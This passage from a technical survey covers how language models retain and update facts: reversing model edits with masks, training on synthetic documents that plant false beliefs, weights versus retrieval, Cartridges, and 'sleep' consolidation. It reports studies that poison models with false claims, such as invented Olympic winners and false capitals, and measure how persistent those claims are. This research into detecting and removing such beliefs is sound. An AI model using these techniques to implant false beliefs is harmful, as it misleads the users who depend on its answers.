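$$L = \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \max(0,\ m - m_{\max}) + \max\!\Big(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)}\Big)$$

The first term keeps the model's output close to that of the original model. The second penalises masking more than a share $m_{\max}$ of the weights, and the third falls to zero once the original answer is more probable than the new one by a set margin. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask per model and editor on many edits (3,000 for ROME), then applied it to edits of facts not used in training.

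| Editor | Model | Weights masked in the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the new one. Before masking, this was true of at most 7 percent of edits. A single mask, typically covering 10 percent of the layer or less, undid about 70 to 80 percent of edits it wasn't trained on. A mask trained on other facts can't supply the original answer for a new one, so that answer was still somewhere in the model.

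Holmov and colleagues also traced the calculation layer by layer. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the vectors, and attention steps in later layers focus on it so heavily that it overrides the original answer. The feed-forward steps in those layers work much as before. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so most edits need the masked weights.

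This would explain why an edited model can name a new capital but get other facts that depend on it wrong, although the reversal curse shows that models also fail to connect facts when nothing is being suppressed. The experiment covers only two editors, and it doesn't show that the old answer survives in the same way after training on thousands of documents, which changes far more weights. But O'Neill and colleagues found traces of old facts, and Palit and colleagues recovered facts by removing a shared shift, which suggests that ordinary training often leaves the old fact in place too.

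Leaving an unwanted fact out of later training doesn't remove it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a Qwen model trained on false capitals gave the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. After 2,048 more training steps on text that left out those countries, it gave the false city on 146. Training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers.

### Training on a denial

People often report a change by denying what used to be true, for example by saying that a rule no longer applies or that a company has not kept its chief executive. A model has little trouble with such a sentence in its prompt, but can have trouble learning from it in training. Slocum and colleagues began every invented document with a line saying that the text was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief, and in a second version they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened the model's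 belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When shown a document and asked whether to trust it, the model could easily point out the warning.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) measured the same effect in Qwen3-8B. One set of documents claims that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, another describes a dentist who doesn't exist, a third is about invented novelists, and a fourth contains a mixture of other inventions. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claim as false after training.

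| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with denials before and after | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents, plus distillation from a teacher told that they are fiction | 95 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Documents, with edited gradients | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The denials made almost no difference. A likely reason is that most of the words in these documents describe Sheeran's victory, and the model predicts them better if it links Sheeran to the gold medal. It could instead learn to expect such words only after a denial, but the loss doesn't require that, and the denial is missing when a user later asks who won.

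Distillation works because the student is trained to produce answers that treat the story as made up. But it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject, and its training questions cover the same claims as the test. Penman's own method doesn't need new questions and answers for each subject. It uses a small network, trained once for about 190 GPU-hours, to adjust the gradients during ordinary training so that the model learns the content as fiction. This worked on documents the network had never processed.

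Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer treated the claim as true. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document did not fully prevent the model from treating the claim as true.

These experiments wrap a short denial around a long text that asserts the claim. A notice that mostly explains the new rule and mentions the old one in passing should do less harm, but neither study tested one. Neither study tested statements with an end date, such as "Rishi Sunak was prime minister until July 2024", either. The nearest evidence is the LoRA experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Llama learned to connect names with dates to some extent. But each entry stated who held a title from a certain day, and none stated that somebody had stopped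 holding it. Until someone tests end dates, training text that names the new holder and the starting date is safer.

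## Accuracy and cost: obscure facts in the weights or in the prompt

Training facts into a model's weights allows shorter prompts than supplying the facts in context. Whether the savings justify the cost of training depends on how many people ask about the facts, how often the facts change and how accurate each method is. *In-Cell Learning* compares the two methods on 2,000 facts so obscure that the unmodified models got only about 16 percent of them right without the facts in the prompt.

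### Writing facts into the rounding error

Developers often release a model in a 4-bit format to save memory. The file stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, plus one scale for every block of 64 weights. Multiplying a code's level by the scale gives the value that the software uses, called the anchor. Many original values round to the same code, and together they fill an interval around the anchor, called a cell. Rounding throws away the weight's position inside its cell, and the method stores new facts there:

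$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA^{\top})$$

$\hat W$ contains the anchors, and $M$ contains the distance from each anchor to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small safety margin. $\tanh$ is always between −1 and 1, so no weight can leave its cell. If an anchor is 0.020 and its $M$ is 0.004, the weight stays between 0.016 and 0.024 however long the training lasts. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which are two small matrices, as in LoRA, and $s$ is a constant.

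Rounding the updated weights therefore reproduces the codes in the original file exactly, which matters to an organization that has certified that file. A developer can ship the two small matrices separately and withdraw the update by deleting them. The update still changes the model's behavior. In the study's other tests, models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights lost 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, after such an update, and gained 1 to 7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

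### Two thousand obscure facts

PopQA is a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, such as who directed a little-known film. The researchers kept questions whose subjects get fewer than 300 Wikipedia page views a month, dropped those that a model could guess, and took the 2,000 most obscure. They wrote three sentences stating each fact and used these 6,000 sentences as both the training text and the documents for retrieval.

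The document store also held 200,000 unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs and came in two versions. In the clean version, each sentence was a separate entry. In the other, each sentence was in the middle of one of the unrelated paragraphs, to imitate a store that cuts documents into larger chunks. The researchers tried vector search and a keyword search that ranks entries by the words they share with the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the average prompt length, including four worked examples.

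| Method | Clean: tokens | Clean: 1.7B | Clean: 4B | Chunks: tokens | Chunks: 1.7B | Chunks: 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 75 | 16 | 16 | 75 | 16 | 16 |
| Facts in the weights | 75 | 82 | 90 | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| Keyword search, 1 result | 92 | 97 | 97 | 212 | 63 | 63 |
| Keyword search, 5 results | 397 | 98 | 98 | 827 | 74 | 75 |
| Vector search, 1 result | 90 | 98 | 99 | 199 | 32 | 30 |
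| Vector search, 5 results | 236 | 99 | 99 | 686 | 41 | 42 |
| Correct passages supplied | 226 | 98 | 99 | 754 | 98 | 98 |
| Weights and keyword search, 1 result | 92 | 98 | 99 | 212 | 79 | 85 |
| Weights and keyword search, 5 results | 397 | 97 | 99 | 827 | 81 | 92 |

Retrieval clearly beat the weights with the clean store, with as few as 15 extra tokens for its best results, but the weights beat every search method with the chunked store. The models still answered 98 percent of the questions when given the correct chunks, so the problem was the search. Five keyword search results contained the answer for 80 percent of the questions, compared with 49 percent for vector search. A chunk's vector mostly represents the paragraph around the fact, and here that paragraph was about something else. In a real store, a chunk that mentions a film's director is usually about the film, so this test is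 probably harder on retrieval than most archives are. However, it contains no questions about time, which are also difficult for retrieval.

Combining the two routes raised the larger model's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent when it received five chunks. Accuracy fell in the other combinations with the chunked store because a wrong passage sometimes led the model away from an answer it had learned. The smaller model dropped from 82 to 79 percent when the search added one chunk. The search found the answer for 64 percent of the questions, so if wrong passages had done no harm, it should have corrected about 64 percent of the smaller model's errors and raised its accuracy to about 93 percent. The gap of 14 or 15 points suggests that wrong chunks spoiled nearly 300 answers.

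### Which matrices hold the facts

In another experiment, the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-weight model on 291 real facts, including drug approvals and lottery draws, and varied which matrices training could change. They tested it on single-fact questions and on 73 two-step questions, which give an illness and ask for the active ingredient of the drug that treats it. When training changed only the attention matrices, the model answered 80 percent of the single-fact questions but only 1.4 percent of the two-step ones. When training changed only the feed-forward matrices, which process each token's vector separately, the scores were 90 and 13 percent. When it changed all the matrices, they were 95 and 9 percent.

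The 1.4 percent is a single question, and the training text probably lowered all these two-step scores. The text never went from the illness to the drug, so the reversal curse blocked the first step, and even models with updates to all matrices got that step right only 4 to 8 percent of the time. After the researchers added a sentence going from the illness to the drug, models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights correctly answered 81 to 95 percent of the two-step questions whose single steps they knew. It is therefore uncertain how much of the attention-only failure would remain with better training text.

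The new scores are far above the 5 to 18 percent that Dai and colleagues found for chains of trained-in facts. A leak may explain part of the gap. In the original text, 324 of the 432 sentences about medicines named the illness and the ingredient together, so a model could reach the answer in one step. If those sentences stayed in the repaired text, the new scores overstate how well the models chain facts.

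Retrieval has to find two sentences for each of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 86 to 68 percent when the researchers added the 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. A model with the facts in its weights and one retrieved sentence in its prompt did best, answering 96 percent of the questions correctly.

### How many questions pay for the training

Let $C$ be the cost of one round of training, $p$ the price of a prompt token and $\Delta$ the number of tokens that training saves on each question. The training pays for itself after

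$$N = \frac{C}{p\,\Delta}$$

questions. Suppose that a GPU costs \$3 an hour and that prompt tokens for a small model cost \$0.10 per million. Both prices are illustrative. Writing 1,000 invented facts into the 1.7-billion-weight model took 11 minutes and writing 3,000 took 80, so an hour is a reasonable guess for the PopQA facts, which makes $C$ \$3.

| Retrieval that training would replace | Tokens saved per question | Break-even number of questions | Questions needed per day if the facts change monthly |
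|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, 1 clean sentence | 15 | 2,000,000 | 67,000 |
| Keyword search, 5 clean sentences | 322 | 93,000 | 3,100 |
| Keyword search, 5 chunks | 752 | 40,000 | 1,300 |

If the facts change every $D$ days and each change requires a new round of training, the system needs $N/D$ questions a day to break even. With daily changes, that is 40,000 a day even in the most favorable row, whereas retrieval needs only a new entry in the store. Training on the changed facts alone would be cheaper, but it makes the model forget older ones. In *In-Cell Learning*, a model trained on six successive updates retained 19 percent of what it had learned in the first. Mixing a sample of the earlier material into each later update raised that to 85 percent, but training on the extra text adds back some of the cost.

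Over 1,000 questions, the 4-billion-weight model makes about 85 more errors when it answers from its weights than when it has five clean sentences in its prompt, but saves about 3 cents by doing so. That saving is gone if a wrong answer costs anyone more than 0.04 cents. The model makes about 150 fewer errors from its weights than with the chunked store, so accuracy is a better reason than cost to train in that case. But better search could bring retrieval close to 98 percent accuracy, and improving search may be a better use of the money than training.

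The calculation also assumes that the updated model runs as fast as the original, but at 4 billion weights it took 0.71 seconds per question, while the original took 0.39 seconds with five chunks in its prompt. The researchers attribute this to their research software, which recalculates the correction on every pass. Until someone fixes that, the updated model costs more per question, so the cost of training is never recovered.

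A larger model with a higher price per token would lower the break-even number, but it would also take longer to train. Writing the 291 real facts into the weights took 14 minutes for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 676 minutes for one with 27 billion. On the same hardware, the larger model's tokens would have to cost about 48 times as much to give the same break-even number.

### Cartridges

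Some methods train a small component for each collection of documents and leave the model's weights unchanged. For Llama 70B, the key and value vectors stored for a 128,000-token prompt, known as the KV cache, take up 84 gigabytes. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cache with a much shorter, trained one.

A Cartridge starts as the key and value vectors of the first few hundred or thousand tokens of the documents. The model then writes questions and answers about passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens. Training adjusts the Cartridge's vectors until the model gives nearly the same next-word probabilities with only the Cartridge loaded as it does with the passage in its prompt. This is context distillation, as in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, but the result is stored in the cache.

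When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge only to predict the next word of the documents, it reproduced them almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions badly. When they trained it on the generated conversations, it matched the full prompt while using up to 10 times less memory on patient records and up to 100 times less on research papers. A LoRA correction of similar size did worse on the documents. As the LoRA correction grew, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent, while with Cartridges it fell only to 54.3.

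Training a Cartridge took about half an hour on eight GPUs, which is \$12 at the price above. If a Cartridge is equivalent to 10,000 tokens and replaces a document of 100,000, it saves 90,000 tokens per question and pays for itself after about 1,300 questions. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for cached text, it takes about 13,000 questions. A Cartridge of that size would probably never pay for itself compared with retrieval, which adds fewer than 800 tokens, so it makes sense mainly for questions that need the whole document.

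Loading two Cartridges together let a model answer questions about two companies' annual reports without further training, so a developer could retrain only the Cartridge whose document has changed. In the staged Wikipedia experiment, however, Cartridges brought no average gain on changed facts.

### Updating the weights while reading

A model can also train on a document as it reads it. Saka (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* The model reads the text in pieces of 128 tokens and sees only the most recent 2,000 or so. After predicting each piece, it takes one training step on that piece, changing only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of its layers. The weights return to their original values before the next document. Reading this way takes 34 to 49 percent longer.

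After weight updates, three models with standard attention predicted the rest of a book better, with 5 to 8 percent lower loss. But the updates did not store facts in a way that let the model look them up. On a test of finding items hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, a model with 27 billion weights scored 87 percent with the whole text in its prompt, 40 percent with only the last part, and 38 percent with the last part after training on the whole text. Saka concludes that the updates adapt the model to a document's style and vocabulary.

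Training 20 times on each fact did store it, though in a narrow form. The test used 100 facts, the same large model and reworded questions:

| Layout of the test question | Fact in the prompt | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer, as in training | 53% | 78% |
| Chat format | 80% | 30% |

Both rows use the same weights. In chat format, accuracy is 80 percent with the fact in the prompt and 30 percent after training, but in the plain layout training does better than the prompt, so testing only one format would be misleading. The model had learned to complete a pattern and could not produce the fact outside it. People mostly use these models in chat format, so the lower row matters more. Training on text in several formats might narrow the gap, as varied examples did for O'Neill and colleagues.

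Training a model with 4 billion weights on 30 such facts in this way also lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. About 24 of the 38 points were lost because answers lacked the marker that the grading program looks for, and the other 14 because the model's reasoning got worse.

Distillation worked much better for a rule. Saka used hidden rules about sets of three whole numbers. Training an 8-billion-weight model on repeated statements of a rule taught it to recite the rule perfectly, but it did no better than chance at judging which new cases fit. When the model instead learned to reproduce the judgments it had made with the rule in its prompt, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule still in the prompt. In a similar run, its mathematics score changed by at most 1.5 points. This method might suit a new threshold for high blood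 pressure, which the model also needs to apply, but the invented rules did not have to replace older versions.

### Moving context into the weights between uses

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) propose that a model alternate between use and periods of "sleep", when it receives no new input and moves what it has recently learned into more permanent weights. Their model has several blocks of weights that update at different speeds. Before a fast block updates and loses some of what it held, the system adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It then trains only those new weights, using the model from before the update as the teacher. The slower block's older weights stay frozen, which is meant to prevent forgetting.

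The other part of sleep, which the researchers call dreaming, builds on SEAL, the earlier method in which a model learns to write its own training text. Dreaming keeps the pieces likely to teach the model most and adds a few random ones. The test is also SEAL's, with closed-book questions about Wikipedia paragraphs:

| Method | One paragraph at a time | 200 paragraphs together |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
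| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain depends on dreaming, which means generating training text. With 200 paragraphs, the lead over SEAL is about 30 of 974 questions, so some of it could be chance. SPA scored about twice as high on the same 200 paragraphs, but it used 3,200 generated texts per paragraph instead of five, so the amount of text probably matters more here than the elaborate memory system.

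That system may be more useful for keeping what a model has learned. When models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other, a model that relied on its context lost most of its gains. Models with sleep kept more, and the one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Models that used Cartridges or ordinary fine-tuning lost at least one language. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a different mechanism. When the context reaches a set length, the model makes extra passes over it, refines a set of temporary weights and then deletes the text. In tests on synthetic tasks, longer sleep improved answers about the deleted text.

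Learning a new language or paragraph adds knowledge that contradicts little of what the model already knew. Under concept drift, the frozen older weights would still hold the old answer, and the new weights would have to override it.
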